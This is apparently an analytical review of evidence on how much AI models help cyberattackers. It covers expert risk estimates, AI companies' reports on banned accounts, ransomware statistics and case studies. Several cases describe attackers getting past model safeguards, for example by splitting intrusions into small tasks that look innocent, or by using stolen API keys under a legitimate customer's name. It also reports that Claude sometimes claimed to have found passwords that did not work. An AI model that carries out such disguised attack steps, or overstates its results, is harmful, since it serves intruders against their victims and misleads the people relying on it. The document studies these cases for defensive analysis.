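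SaferAI's figure of 200 attempts per group shows how much guesswork this involves. It is a compromise between three estimates: 150, based on how much work ten people can do; 350, based on past successes; and 400, based on how often a group needs a payment to stay motivated. The 350 assumes that each of the ten people succeeds three or four times a year and that one attempt in ten works. However, much of the underlying data is per affiliate, and SaferAI treats an affiliate as a whole group when it counts attackers. If the whole group succeeded three or four times a year, the estimate would be 35. Some of the data does come from convictions of individuals, so the right answer may lie in between.

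The baseline is even coarser for the most capable attackers, OC4 and OC5. SaferAI doesn't divide broad steps such as "initial access" for these groups, because their methods are often unknown or vary too much. This is sensible, but an estimator who doesn't know how an attacker gets in can hardly judge which part of the work AI would improve. Private incident records could fill some of the gaps for criminals, but would help less with operations that no victim has detected.

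### Asking about the total instead

*Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* is SaferAI's plain-language account of the study. In a discussion of it, a critic argued that experts would do better if asked directly for the total yearly damage, because multiplying fixed factors leaves out how attackers and defenders react. Attackers may rush to a method once it proves profitable, and defenders may spend more as losses mount. The SaferAI team agreed that this omission was probably the biggest drawback of its models, but replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that people asked about the total may each have a different attack in mind.

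A model that omits reactions is probably more likely to miss a surge in crime than a surge in espionage, because criminals choose their targets more freely than spies do. But it will also miss the defences that a surge would provoke.

Halstead and Righetti (2026) used both approaches in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. A worm is malware that spreads from computer to computer by itself. They studied worms that destroy or encrypt data, like WannaCry and NotPetya, which they estimate caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage in 2017. Both worms used "elite exploits", which can take over widely used software without the user doing anything. The US National Security Agency developed the exploits, and attackers used them within two months of a leak.

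Between July 2025 and January 2026, Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters in rounds of 17 to 21 people. They asked what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone for three months, to develop an elite exploit. In that scenario, the median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected yearly damage from such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

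These estimates support the idea that uplift to attackers well below the top tier could do enormous harm. They don't show that moderately skilled hackers would gain more than states, because the question assumed the uplift instead of asking respondents to estimate it. Respondents broadly agreed on the size of the risk but disagreed strongly about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-tier attackers are. They thought safeguards on AI models would mainly hinder less skilled attackers, so the ranking of tiers could depend on how developers release a model.

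Worms are single disasters, the kind of harm AI companies' safety policies usually address. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* points out that cybercrime does its damage through many separate incidents. A company that looks only for catastrophes could therefore overlook a large increase in harm from ordinary criminals.

The survey's median expert expected AI to give moderately skilled hackers this ability in 2031, and its median superforecaster expected it in 2029. By July 2026, after the arrival of Claude Mythos, Halstead and Righetti thought both dates were conservative. They did not think AI had given these hackers the ability yet, because Anthropic had not publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards against hacking. The open-weight GLM-5.3 has since weakened that reason.

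## What AI companies see when attackers use their models

When someone uses Claude or ChatGPT to break into a network, the developer may have a record of every request and, if an agent did the work, every command it ran. These records come from real attacks, unlike the controlled tests, and they show what the AI did, which SaferAI's experts had to guess. But they don't show what the same attacker would have achieved without AI, so they aren't enough to measure uplift.

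### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned more accounts that year, but the researchers included only those with enough detail to map onto the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. The sample therefore probably favours people who used Claude heavily. It also leaves out everyone Anthropic failed to catch.

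Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks. About 69% used it to develop malware or other tools, but only 54 of the 832 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement within a victim's network. During the year, use shifted slightly towards work inside victims' networks, with searches for user accounts on a victim's system rising by 8.9% and phishing falling by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues also saw more people with low or moderate skills using Claude in live attacks. In 2024 the NCSC expected that AI would not help novices with lateral movement, but that view was beginning to look out of date.

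Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up scores for the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their factors, so a zero for any factor makes the total zero. Under such a formula, someone who used Claude to build working malware would score zero if Anthropic knew of no victim. Adding the factors still gives that person a score above zero, which is sensible when the aim is to decide which accounts deserve attention.

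It is much less useful for measuring uplift, as an example with invented points shows.

| | Threat profile | Model's contribution | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State spy who uses AI for minor chores | 30 | 5 | 30 | 65 |
| Novice who could do nothing without AI | 5 | 30 | 10 | 45 |

The spy gets the higher score, although AI made far more difference to the novice. Even the middle column doesn't measure uplift, because a professional who hands Claude a week of routine programming receives a large contribution but could have done the work anyway. Guru and colleagues say that the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

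### Does skill predict risk?

Guru and colleagues removed technical sophistication from the score and compared it with the remaining parts. The correlation was only 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in sophistication therefore account for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score (0.28 squared). The number of techniques an attacker used was an equally poor predictor, with a correlation of 0.27.

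Guru and colleagues conclude that the attackers who get the most uplift are not necessarily the more sophisticated ones. The data don't support that conclusion, because the score has no baseline. If the score did measure uplift, a correlation of 0.28 would mean that skilled attackers gained slightly more than unskilled ones, the opposite of what the common argument predicts.

The way accounts entered the sample may also have weakened the correlation. Anthropic is most likely to notice people who show obvious skill or do obvious harm. Unskilled people who do little harm mostly escape notice, so the sample leaves out most of the accounts that would pair low skill with low risk. The most skilled attackers may be missing too, because they hide better.

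### The rise from 33% to 56%

The share of the accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

If attackers had not changed, Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times as good at catching riskier accounts, relative to low-risk ones, to produce the same rise. That would be a big improvement in six months, but it is conceivable because Anthropic expanded its detection of hacking after it discovered a major espionage campaign in September 2025, just as the second half of the study began.

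The increase most likely has more than one cause. Claude's models improved during the year, and an attacker who failed with the spring model might have succeeded with the winter one. But the percentages are shares of the accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, so they would also rise if low-risk users moved to another company's model, even if nobody's attacks became more serious.

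### State-linked espionage

The espionage campaign scored 100, the maximum. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them.

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. Claude mapped networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data it took. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. They built the software that split each attack into small tasks that looked innocent on their own.

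In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. At those rates, one person could in principle supervise between six and 120 such tasks at once. The real number would be lower because people had to check Claude's results. It sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a discovery.

The group could probably have broken into some of the same organisations without AI. Anthropic describes it as well resourced, and it relied mostly on hacking tools that anyone can download. But it could not easily have attacked 30 organisations with so few people, so AI seems to have increased the volume of its work more than its skill. Nobody has published how many organisations the group attacked in a typical month before it used Claude, so the increase can't be calculated. The 80–90% figure does not measure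 labour saved either, since an agent may do a lot of work that a person would have skipped.

A later case is closer to the top tier. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation that matches the behaviour of Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including embassies, defence bodies and makers of drone parts. The operators used AI to build phishing sites, run parts of the break-ins and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. They also had AI agents check whether security products could recognise their malware and, if so, rewrite it until it was no longer recognised. People stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

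This weakens one argument for thinking that spies gain least. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at only 52% of evasion tasks in Irregular's tests, which are poor odds for a spy who gets one chance, but someone testing malware in private can try as many times as he likes. If each attempt had a 52% chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one of five would succeed about 97% of the time. A model that fails half the time may therefore be good enough for this part of the work, although a private test can't reproduce everything that might reveal an intruder, such as odd behaviour on the victim's network.

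Midnight Blizzard could have mounted attacks without AI, since state spies have long written their own malware and replaced it when defenders learned to recognise it. AI probably helped by letting the group replace malware faster and more cheaply, which would matter most against defenders who rely on recognising known malware.

### Criminal groups

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported the first zero-day exploit held by attackers that Google believed AI had helped develop. Several prominent criminals were planning to use it against many victims at once. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password, in a popular server management tool. Google told the tool's developer about the flaw, which may have prevented the attack.

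Google is highly confident that the criminals used AI both to find the flaw and to exploit it, though it doesn't think they used its own model, Gemini. Their code contained long explanatory comments of the kind that language models write, and a severity rating that a model had apparently made up. This is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code. Google also cites the type of flaw. The developer had written a mistaken assumption about trust into the program's logic, and language models are better than conventional scanning tools at spotting such mistakes.

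People planned the campaign, and they would still have needed victims' passwords, because the exploit bypassed only the second login check. Without AI, the group could have bought an exploit, paid a specialist to look for one, or used flaws that were already public. Google's evidence doesn't show whether AI gave these criminals an ability they lacked or just a cheaper way to get something they could already afford.

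TeamPCP, a criminal group that tampers with software other companies depend on, seems to have gained less from AI. Its first major target was Trivy, a free security scanner that as many as 10,000 companies use. The group used an AI agent to make the scanner expose a key to the project's account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and then released malicious versions of Trivy. Google's incident responders dealt with many of the resulting break-ins. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, TeamPCP partnered with ransomware and extortion groups to make money from the passwords and keys it stole.

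People therefore chose the targets, arranged the partnerships and collected the money. One of TeamPCP's hackers said the attack on Trivy wasn't highly sophisticated. Criminals were slipping malicious code into shared software long before language models could help them, so the group could probably have run a similar campaign without AI, perhaps more slowly. Much of the damage came from the choice of target, because one compromised tool gave the group a way into many companies.

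Anthropic's cases involving ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it unless paid, fit better with CrowdStrike's view that the middle tier of attackers gains most. In one case, suspected affiliates broke into a software company and copied login tokens for more than 40 of its corporate customers in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. In another, they went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. The operators often didn't understand the victims' systems and left the details to the AI.

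One would expect these gains if AI relieved a shortage of skilled staff. But Anthropic does not say how long the same people took before they had Claude. ShinyHunters was already carrying out large thefts, and a skilled intruder with a powerful token can move quickly without AI. One affiliate used an ordinary scanning program, not AI, to search 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code.

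### North Korean workers and thieves

North Korea has used AI for several kinds of work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) covered fake IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities, and whose methods were consistent with North Korea's. A model can write a convincing application and help with the programming afterwards, but a person still has to get through the interview, keep the employer's trust and move the salary out of the country.

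The thieves and spies used AI much as other programmers do. OpenAI's *Cyber threat actors* (2025) describes accounts, potentially linked to North Korea, whose users researched hacking tools, phishing and cryptocurrency targets. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes Korean-speaking users who asked for help with malware and the systems that control it remotely. Their activity overlapped with a known campaign against foreign embassies in South Korea.

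By May 2026 Google was seeing more ambitious uses of AI. A North Korean group called APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check that exploits for them worked. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks this gave the group a larger arsenal than it could practically have managed without AI. Such explicit comparisons with what attackers could do without AI are rare, but Google doesn't publish the size of the arsenal or say how many of the exploits the group used.

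North Korea was stealing on a large scale before these tools existed, so its thieves could do without them. The fake workers may have gained more, because someone who lacks the English or programming skill to hold a job might not last a month without a model, while an experienced thief mostly saves time. If so, calling North Korea a middle-tier attacker hides the fact that some of its people gain much more from AI than others.

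### The breach of the Mexican government

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies. Accounts differ on whether one person was responsible. Mexico Business News' *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* refers to a single hacker, who exploited at least 20 security flaws. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* describes a small group. Both rely on Gambit Security, a company that recovered a large collection of the attacker's files.

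The stolen data included 195 million identity and tax records, according to Live Science. That is an enormous theft for one person or a few people. The figure is larger than Mexico's population, so it can't be a count of living Mexicans.

Dragos' *AI in the Breach* gives the best account of who did what, though it covers a part of the attack that failed, the intrusion at a water and drainage utility. Claude did most of the technical work there. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), which covers the same analysis, Claude planned the break-in, wrote tools and read equipment manuals to work out likely passwords, while OpenAI's models did analysis. Most of the 350 files that Dragos studied were malicious scripts written by AI. The attackers, who had no earlier experience with industrial systems, took over much of the utility's office network, then tried and failed to reach the systems that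 control its equipment.

Without AI, people with no industrial experience probably wouldn't have known that the control systems were worth attacking, let alone how to try. It is harder to estimate how much of the rest of the breach they could have carried out without AI. An ordinary hacker with patience can get into a neglected government server, and these agencies had at least 20 exploitable flaws, which suggests they were not well defended. Getting into nine of them in about ten weeks would have been difficult for one person, though a small experienced team might have managed it.

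This evidence generally leaves the attacker's own skill uncertain, because the files and account records show only what the person and the model did together. Anthropic's report includes a lone hacktivist (a politically motivated hacker) who went after 42 European political parties, media organisations and related targets and broke into at least 14. He exploited an undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress and built a search engine for the personal data he stole. Anthropic presents the case as AI turning a low-level hacktivist into something like a state hacking unit, but he may already have been a very good programmer who had never attracted attention.

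Another of Anthropic's cases involved two undergraduates who had training and knew what to ask for. They belonged to a Chinese-speaking group that had Claude look for flaws in security products and network equipment around the clock, and one line of work produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. One of the students had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking at another. The case therefore doesn't show that AI has made skill unnecessary.

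Anthropic says an attack's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* takes this to mean AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers had over lone criminals. But if investigators can't tell an unskilled attacker with AI from a skilled one, they also can't tell how much of the result to credit to the AI. Anthropic says these campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, but gives no figures to support the comparison.

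### What one company cannot see

Each AI company sees only its own users. Google found the criminals' zero-day through its wider security research, and whichever company supplied the model may never have known. The Mexican attacker used models from two companies, so neither would have seen the whole operation in its own records. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) acknowledges that attackers may use different models at different points in their work.

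Even the activity a company sees can be unrepresentative of how an attacker uses AI. In October 2026, OpenAI banned the accounts of a Russian influence operation in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with it. A hacking group could use one company's model for paperwork and another's for exploits.

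A company publishes only some of the misuse it sees. OpenAI's October 2025 reports included several hacking cases. OpenAI's other *Cyber Operation* case study (2025) covers accounts it linked to Russian-speaking criminals, who wanted help with programs for stealing passwords and controlling victims' computers. OpenAI's *Phishing and scripting support* (2025) covers users who seemed to be working for Chinese intelligence and were interested in Taiwan's semiconductor industry.

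Its main threat reports since then have been about other things. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), from February, deals mostly with scams and influence operations. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* followed in June, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) in August. Hackers kept using ChatGPT's models, though someone who read only these reports might not realize it. The Mexican attacker was using GPT-4.1 until February 2026, and the careless hacker whose files OALABS obtained used GPT-5.2.

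Anthropic warns that the cases in its September 2026 report are not typical and that it chose them because they were notable or new. Such a selection leaves out people who asked for help, got a useless answer and gave up. A reader who sees only the successes will overestimate what AI does for the average attacker in any tier. The companies also have mixed motives, since a dramatic case can advertise a model's capability but a long list of crimes makes its safeguards look weak.

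Attackers also disguise who they are. Google Threat Intelligence Group has seen China-linked groups share pools of accounts and use software that opens and cancels accounts automatically. Other attackers steal the digital keys that businesses use to pay for AI, so their requests appear under a legitimate customer's name. The hacktivist in Anthropic's report ran his campaign this way for a month. Because 100 banned accounts may belong to 100 attackers or to one, the number of accounts a company bans is a poor measure of how many attackers it has found.

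Recognising a state unit is harder still, because companies often rely on what others have already published. OpenAI matched the Korean-speaking users to a security firm's earlier report. In the Chinese case, someone had registered an account with an email address reportedly also used to send phishing messages. If no outsider has described a unit, companies have nothing to match its members against, and members who use ChatGPT for programming help could look like ordinary programmers.

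The most capable units may not use these services. A state that wants to keep its targets secret has good reason not to send them to an American company, and it can train a private model or run an open-weight one on its own computers. AI companies would then see nothing whether AI had helped the unit a great deal or not at all, so seeing nothing isn't evidence for either.

The known Chinese and Russian campaigns show that some state hackers find commercial models useful enough to risk exposure. These hackers may be less cautious than others, or lack a good private model, so their gains can't be taken as typical of the whole top tier. They also weren't using the strongest models available. Anthropic's September 2026 report found no hacking cases involving its Mythos-class models, so the company's records cover only what attackers did with weaker ones.

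The missing baseline is easier to recover for criminal groups. ShinyHunters broke into victims' systems before it used Claude, and those victims' records could show how long the break-ins took and how many people seemed to be involved. Researchers could combine these with Anthropic's account records to compare the group before and after it started using Claude. They would still have to account for changes in its membership and choice of victims, but the comparison would come much closer to measuring uplift than a risk score does.

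## What incident responders and police know about criminal attackers

Ransomware is probably the easiest kind of cybercrime to measure, because an attacker who wants money has to contact the victim. Incident responders can examine the victim's computers and usually work out how the intruders got in, how long they stayed and what mistakes they made. Professional negotiators see what the gang demands and what the victim pays. Companies that trace cryptocurrency add up the payments. Police who seize a gang's servers, and researchers who read its leaked chats, learn about its staff and failures. Together, these groups have most of the data needed for a baseline, but they count different things and rarely sort attackers by tier.

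### Ransomware before AI agents

AI agents that could carry out much of an attack appeared in 2025, so figures up to 2024 are a fair baseline for measuring their effect. In *M-Trends 2025*, Google's Mandiant reported that intruders in its 2024 cases spent a median of 11 days in the network before the victim found out, down from 16 days in 2022. When the attackers announced themselves, usually with a ransom note, the median was five days.

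Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, estimated in early 2025 that ransomware victims had paid about $1.25 billion in 2023 and $814 million in 2024. Attackers' income therefore fell by about a third while chatbots were improving, partly because more victims refused to pay. Coveware, a firm that negotiates with ransomware gangs, found that the share of victims who paid fell from 85% in early 2019 to 23% in the third quarter of 2025.

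Ransom payments vary a lot from one quarter to the next. *AI-Powered Ransomware* (DeGrazia, 2026) describes a spike in Coveware's figures for the second quarter of 2025. The median payment was about $400,000 in that quarter and $140,000 in the next. Any estimate of AI's effect on payments would therefore depend heavily on which quarter was used as the baseline.

Surveys of victims give much higher payment rates. Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report*, from a company that sells protection for login systems, puts the share of victims who paid at 78% in 2024, 69% in 2025 and 59% in 2026. Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* puts it at 54%. Victims who hire a negotiator may be better prepared to refuse, and people who answer a security company's questionnaire may not be typical either. Coveware's and Semperis' figures differ, but both show payment becoming less common.

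Gangs have had to work harder for the same money. If the share of victims who pay falls from 78% to 59%, a gang needs 32% more victims to collect the same number of ransoms. A rise in attacks could therefore be a response to falling income, whether or not AI made the attacks easier.

Harm can also rise while criminals earn less. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 IT and security leaders whose organisations had suffered an attack, found that the median ransom demand and payment both fell. But SecureWorld's *The Evolution of Ransomware in 2026* (2026) reports that the average cost of recovery, excluding any ransom, rose from $1.53 million to $1.7 million. Organisations with 100 to 250 employees fell further behind larger ones at stopping attackers before they encrypted data.

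The same survey found that exploited software flaws were no longer the most common way for attackers to get in, as they had been for three years. Their share fell from 32% to 18%, below malicious email (26%) and phishing (24%). This fits the NCSC's 2024 forecast that AI would mainly improve deception, although the survey doesn't show that AI caused the change. The change also shows how quickly a baseline can go out of date, since SaferAI's ransomware model assumed that 29% of the relevant attacks began with a software flaw.

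Sophos (2026) collected the answers between January and March, just before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. If models that find flaws are changing what criminals do, the 18% should rise in the next survey.

### What leaks and seizures show about gangs

Conti was one of the largest ransomware gangs when it declared support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. A Ukrainian researcher responded by leaking tens of thousands of its internal messages. In *Conti Ransomware Group Diaries* (2022), the journalist Brian Krebs describes Conti as much like an ordinary software company, with departments, managers and up to about 100 salaried staff, many of whom earned only $1,000 to $2,000 a month.

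Those wages are hard to reconcile with the argument that AI helps middle-tier attackers because they lack staff and money. If 100 people each earned $2,000 a month, their wages would total $2.4 million a year. Chainalysis estimated that Conti took at least $180 million in 2021, so replacing all 100 with software would have saved it little more than 1% of its income.

Conti's main difficulty was recruiting and keeping people. It advertised on ordinary Russian job sites, some recruits didn't know what business they had joined, and many soon left. An AI agent would help such a gang mainly by doing work that it would otherwise have to recruit and retain people for. An agent also wouldn't leak the gang's chats over a political statement, though the AI company's records of what the agent did could be just as revealing. Smaller gangs may also be short of money, but Conti's accounts don't cover them.

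The next big leak, published in February 2025, contains about 200,000 messages that the Black Basta gang wrote between September 2023 and September 2024, when chatbots were already common. In *Analysis of Black Basta Ransomware Chat Leaks* (2025), the security company Trellix found that members had used ChatGPT to write formal letters in English, translate malware between programming languages and fix errors in code. So 2024 isn't a baseline completely free of AI use. A responder investigating one of Black Basta's attacks would have had little chance of noticing any of this, because the gang did the work on its own computers.

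Police learned most about how criminal attackers fail from LockBit, a gang that rented its ransomware to affiliates for a share of the ransom. Britain's National Crime Agency and its partners seized LockBit's systems in February 2024 and later published how far its 194 affiliates had got in their attacks.

| Stage reached | Affiliates | Share of all affiliates |
|---|---|---|
| Joined LockBit | 194 | 100% |
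| Built at least one attack | 148 | 76% |
| Negotiated with a victim | 119 | 61% |
| Apparently received a ransom | 80 | 41% |

More than half of the affiliates seem to have earned nothing, even though they had professional ransomware and the most feared name in the business. Good tools were not enough, which supports what Hughes and colleagues found on criminal forums, where beginners already had ready-made tools and still struggled to make money.

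An AI agent that guided the 46 LockBit affiliates who never built an attack might help some of them carry out attacks. The 80 who got paid had less room to raise their success rate, but they could have used AI to attack more victims. The seizure doesn't show which change would do more harm, because LockBit's best affiliates probably did a disproportionate share of the damage.

The agency also counted more than 7,000 attacks built with LockBit's service between June 2022 and February 2024. That is about 47 for each of the 148 affiliates, or 28 a year. SaferAI had assumed 200 attempts a year for a ten-person group. The two figures may be compatible, since an affiliate could be one person or a whole group, and many attempts fail before the attacker needs any ransomware. But the agency's count is one of the few measured figures available for attempts rather than successes, and getting it required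 a police operation.

### Why counts of victims disagree

Most published counts of ransomware victims come from leak sites, where gangs name organisations and threaten to publish their data. According to SecurityBrief Asia's *AI-driven ransomware attacks surge, most go unreported* (2026), the security company BlackFog counted 7,079 victims on these sites in 2025, and attacks that victims had not disclosed rose by 37%. Digital IT News' *KELA Report Shows Surge in Cybercrime Driven by AI Threats* (2026) gives a count of 7,549, up 45%. TechNadu's *Ransomware Attacks Surged 58% in 2025, New Report Finds* (2026) reports a third estimate, from the firm GuidePoint.

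Other measures rose slightly or fell. Malwarebytes found an increase of only 8% in 2025 and said that intrusions by people at keyboards still dominated, according to TechCentral.ie's *Autonomous attacks ushered cybercrime into AI era in 2025* (2026). *Kaspersky 2026 Ransomware Report Details Shifting Threats* (Apostol, 2026) reports that the share of organisations affected fell in every region.

Part of the disagreement may arise because leak sites mainly list victims who haven't paid, so the lists grow when more victims refuse, even if the number of attacks stays the same. If there were 10,000 attacks each year, Semperis' payment rates would mean that the number of victims who didn't pay rose from 2,200 in 2024 to 3,100 in 2025, or 41%. That would account for most or all of the rise on the leak sites. If the payment rate fell only from 25% to 23%, which is closer to Coveware's recent figures,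 the number who didn't pay would rise by less than 3%. Nobody can tell how much of the 2025 "surge" was real without knowing which payment rate applies to the organisations that gangs list.

Gangs also lie. Bitdefender (2026) called the sudden rise of a group named 0APT a hoax. Bitdefender's *Business Insights* (2026) describes another growing problem, in which two gangs list the same victim.

The number of gangs is rising too, as one would expect if AI made it easier to start one. The response firm S-RM dealt with 67 ransomware groups in 2025, up from 58 the year before, according to DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026). Help Net Security's *Ransomware in 2026* (2026) reports that new groups added victims in the first part of 2026 without displacing the established ones. But police action can also increase the number of gangs, because when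 a big gang collapses, its affiliates have to go elsewhere. TechNadu describes Qilin and Akira replacing LockBit and another gang, Alphv.

### The surge of October 2026

Stronger evidence of a rise in attacks came at the end of 2026 from a Reuters survey of 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms about what the industry calls "Black October". Most reported sharp increases in break-ins, according to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026).

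| Firm | What it counted | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint | Calls from regular customers for response teams | Five times as many |
| Wiz | Requests to investigate suspected breaches | Three times as many |
| Sygnia | Attacks | Three times as many as a year earlier |
| Cisco | Incidents | More than double its 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents | Up 72% on a year earlier |
| LevelBlue | Incidents | Up 60% on a year earlier |
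| Rapid7 | Incidents | Up 41% on a year earlier, severe cases level |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | Up 27% on a year earlier |
| Sophos, Huntress | Incidents | Flat on a year earlier |

Calls for help can rise faster than attacks, because a victim rejected by one firm calls another. Sygnia's chief executive, Guy Segal, said that on 29 October alone the firm rejected as many victims as it had from January to June. If 100 victims each call one firm in a normal month, and 150 victims each call two firms in a busy one, requests triple while the number of victims rises by half. Some callers may not have been attacked at all. *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) describes responders struggling with false alarms as well as attacks.

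Counts of incidents, by contrast, can understate growth in attacks, because a firm that is already full can't take on more cases. Attacks that needed a responder probably increased a lot, but the survey can't show by how much.

It is even harder to say who was responsible. Rapid7's Christiaan Beek said lower-level intrusions were rising sharply while severe incidents stayed level, as one would expect if AI helped more people start attacks than finish them. Similarly, in RAND's trial, AI helped novices most with the first questions. But Arctic Wolf, eSentire and Veeam reported increases of around two-thirds in incidents or critical cases. None of these firms sorted its figures by the attacker's skill.

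Counting incidents also hides the largest losses, because a huge theft counts the same as a break-in at a primary school. On 29 October hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, more than seven times what Chainalysis estimated all ransomware victims paid in 2024.

The firms mostly blamed AI, especially freely available agents. They may well be right, given how quickly these tools had improved, but a rise in cases is not evidence of what caused it. To get that evidence, an investigator has to find signs of AI in a particular attack.

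### How an investigator recognises AI

Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* is an unusually careful account of one such investigation. In September 2026 an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware gang broke into a UK school network and used it to reach other schools. The security company Bitdefender concluded that a person had directed the attack and that an AI agent had probably done much of the detailed work.

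Baciu distinguishes between AI that writes malware, AI that helps human programmers write it, and AI that runs the break-in by choosing commands, reading the results and trying again. The 3AM attacker seemed to have used AI to run the break-in part of the time. Apart from the program that encrypted the files, almost everything the attacker used was standard Windows software or a publicly available tool.

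Some of the evidence was in the attacker's commands and scripts. One attempt to reach the school's backup software used connection details that didn't match the manufacturer's instructions, the kind of mistake a model makes when it writes from memory. The scripts also labelled their own output and came in numbered versions.

The timing was more persuasive. After one command failed, the attacker repeated it 41 seconds later, made a small change 49 seconds after that, and 47 seconds later had rewritten the command for a different tool. A person would normally need longer for a complete rewrite than for a small change. Across nine retries, the delay was always between 40 and 101 seconds, however much the attacker changed. Starting a new task took minutes. Bitdefender attributes this pattern to a person choosing each task and a model handling the retries.

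The investigators never saw the attacker's computer, so they couldn't identify the model, tell whether it ran locally or establish that it was connected to the school's network. Somebody might have been copying commands and error messages back and forth by hand. Prepared scripts could also have produced some of this pattern, though they would be less likely to contain a mistake about the backup software.

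The case is good evidence that a criminal used AI, but weak evidence of how much it helped. The nine retries took at most 101 seconds each, or about 15 minutes in total. If a person would have needed ten minutes for each, AI saved about an hour and a quarter on that part of the attack, which is not much in an operation that usually takes days. AI may have saved far more time over the whole attack, especially if the affiliate didn't know how to link school networks together, but Bitdefender couldn't know whether that was the case.

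Uplift is even harder to judge from other signs of AI use. IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* (2026) describes malware from an early 2026 attack that a model had probably written. The attackers belonged to a well-known extortion group, so they presumably had other malware available.

### The claim that AI was linked to 84% of attacks

In October 2026, CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) reported a much higher figure from the latest Semperis survey. The survey covered 1,200 IT and security professionals, all at organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack, according to *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees' homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026).

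The CBS headline is about attacks, but the article's first sentence is about victims. The difference matters because some 69% of the organisations had suffered several successful attacks in a year. If 100 organisations each suffered three attacks, and 84 of them reported AI in one of the three, AI would have affected 84% of victims but only 28% of attacks. Semperis makes the same mistake on its own website, where it gives the figure as 84% "of attacks".

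"Linked" also covers two different things. Semperis says 40% of respondents were victims of an "AI-based" attack and 44% said attackers had exploited the victim's own AI systems. These figures add up to 84%, which suggests how Semperis reached the total, though the company doesn't explain the calculation. An intruder who steals data through a company's chatbot has found a new kind of target, but this isn't uplift, because the attacker may not have used AI at all. So at most 40% of respondents described the kind of attack the headline suggests.

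It is also unclear how they could have known. Bitdefender's specialists needed second-by-second records to conclude that AI had probably run part of one attack. An IT manager who received a well-written phishing email in 2026 might reasonably suspect AI, but would have little way to confirm it. Proofpoint's finding that 65% of victims "confirmed" AI had made the attack more effective is even more doubtful, because the victims would have to know how the attack would have gone without AI.

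The survey has no real baseline either. Semperis (2026) announced "increases in AI-driven attacks", but the only results its summary compares with earlier years are payment rates. The sample has also changed. For its *2024 Ransomware Risk Report* (2024), Semperis surveyed 900 professionals in four countries, including some whose organisations had not been targeted by ransomware gangs that year, and Semperis (2025) covered nearly 1,500 organisations.

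Even if criminals really did use AI in 84% of attacks, the figure would measure how common AI was, not how much it helped them. Nearly all of the same criminals also use search engines. The 84% would include both a gang that asked a chatbot to tidy up its ransom note and a novice who couldn't have attacked anyone without an AI agent.

### The PHP flaws and the limits that remain

If AI had removed most of what holds criminals back, the PHP flaws of October 2026 should have caused a disaster. An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had reported after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Claims Journal reports that European governments took websites offline the same day.

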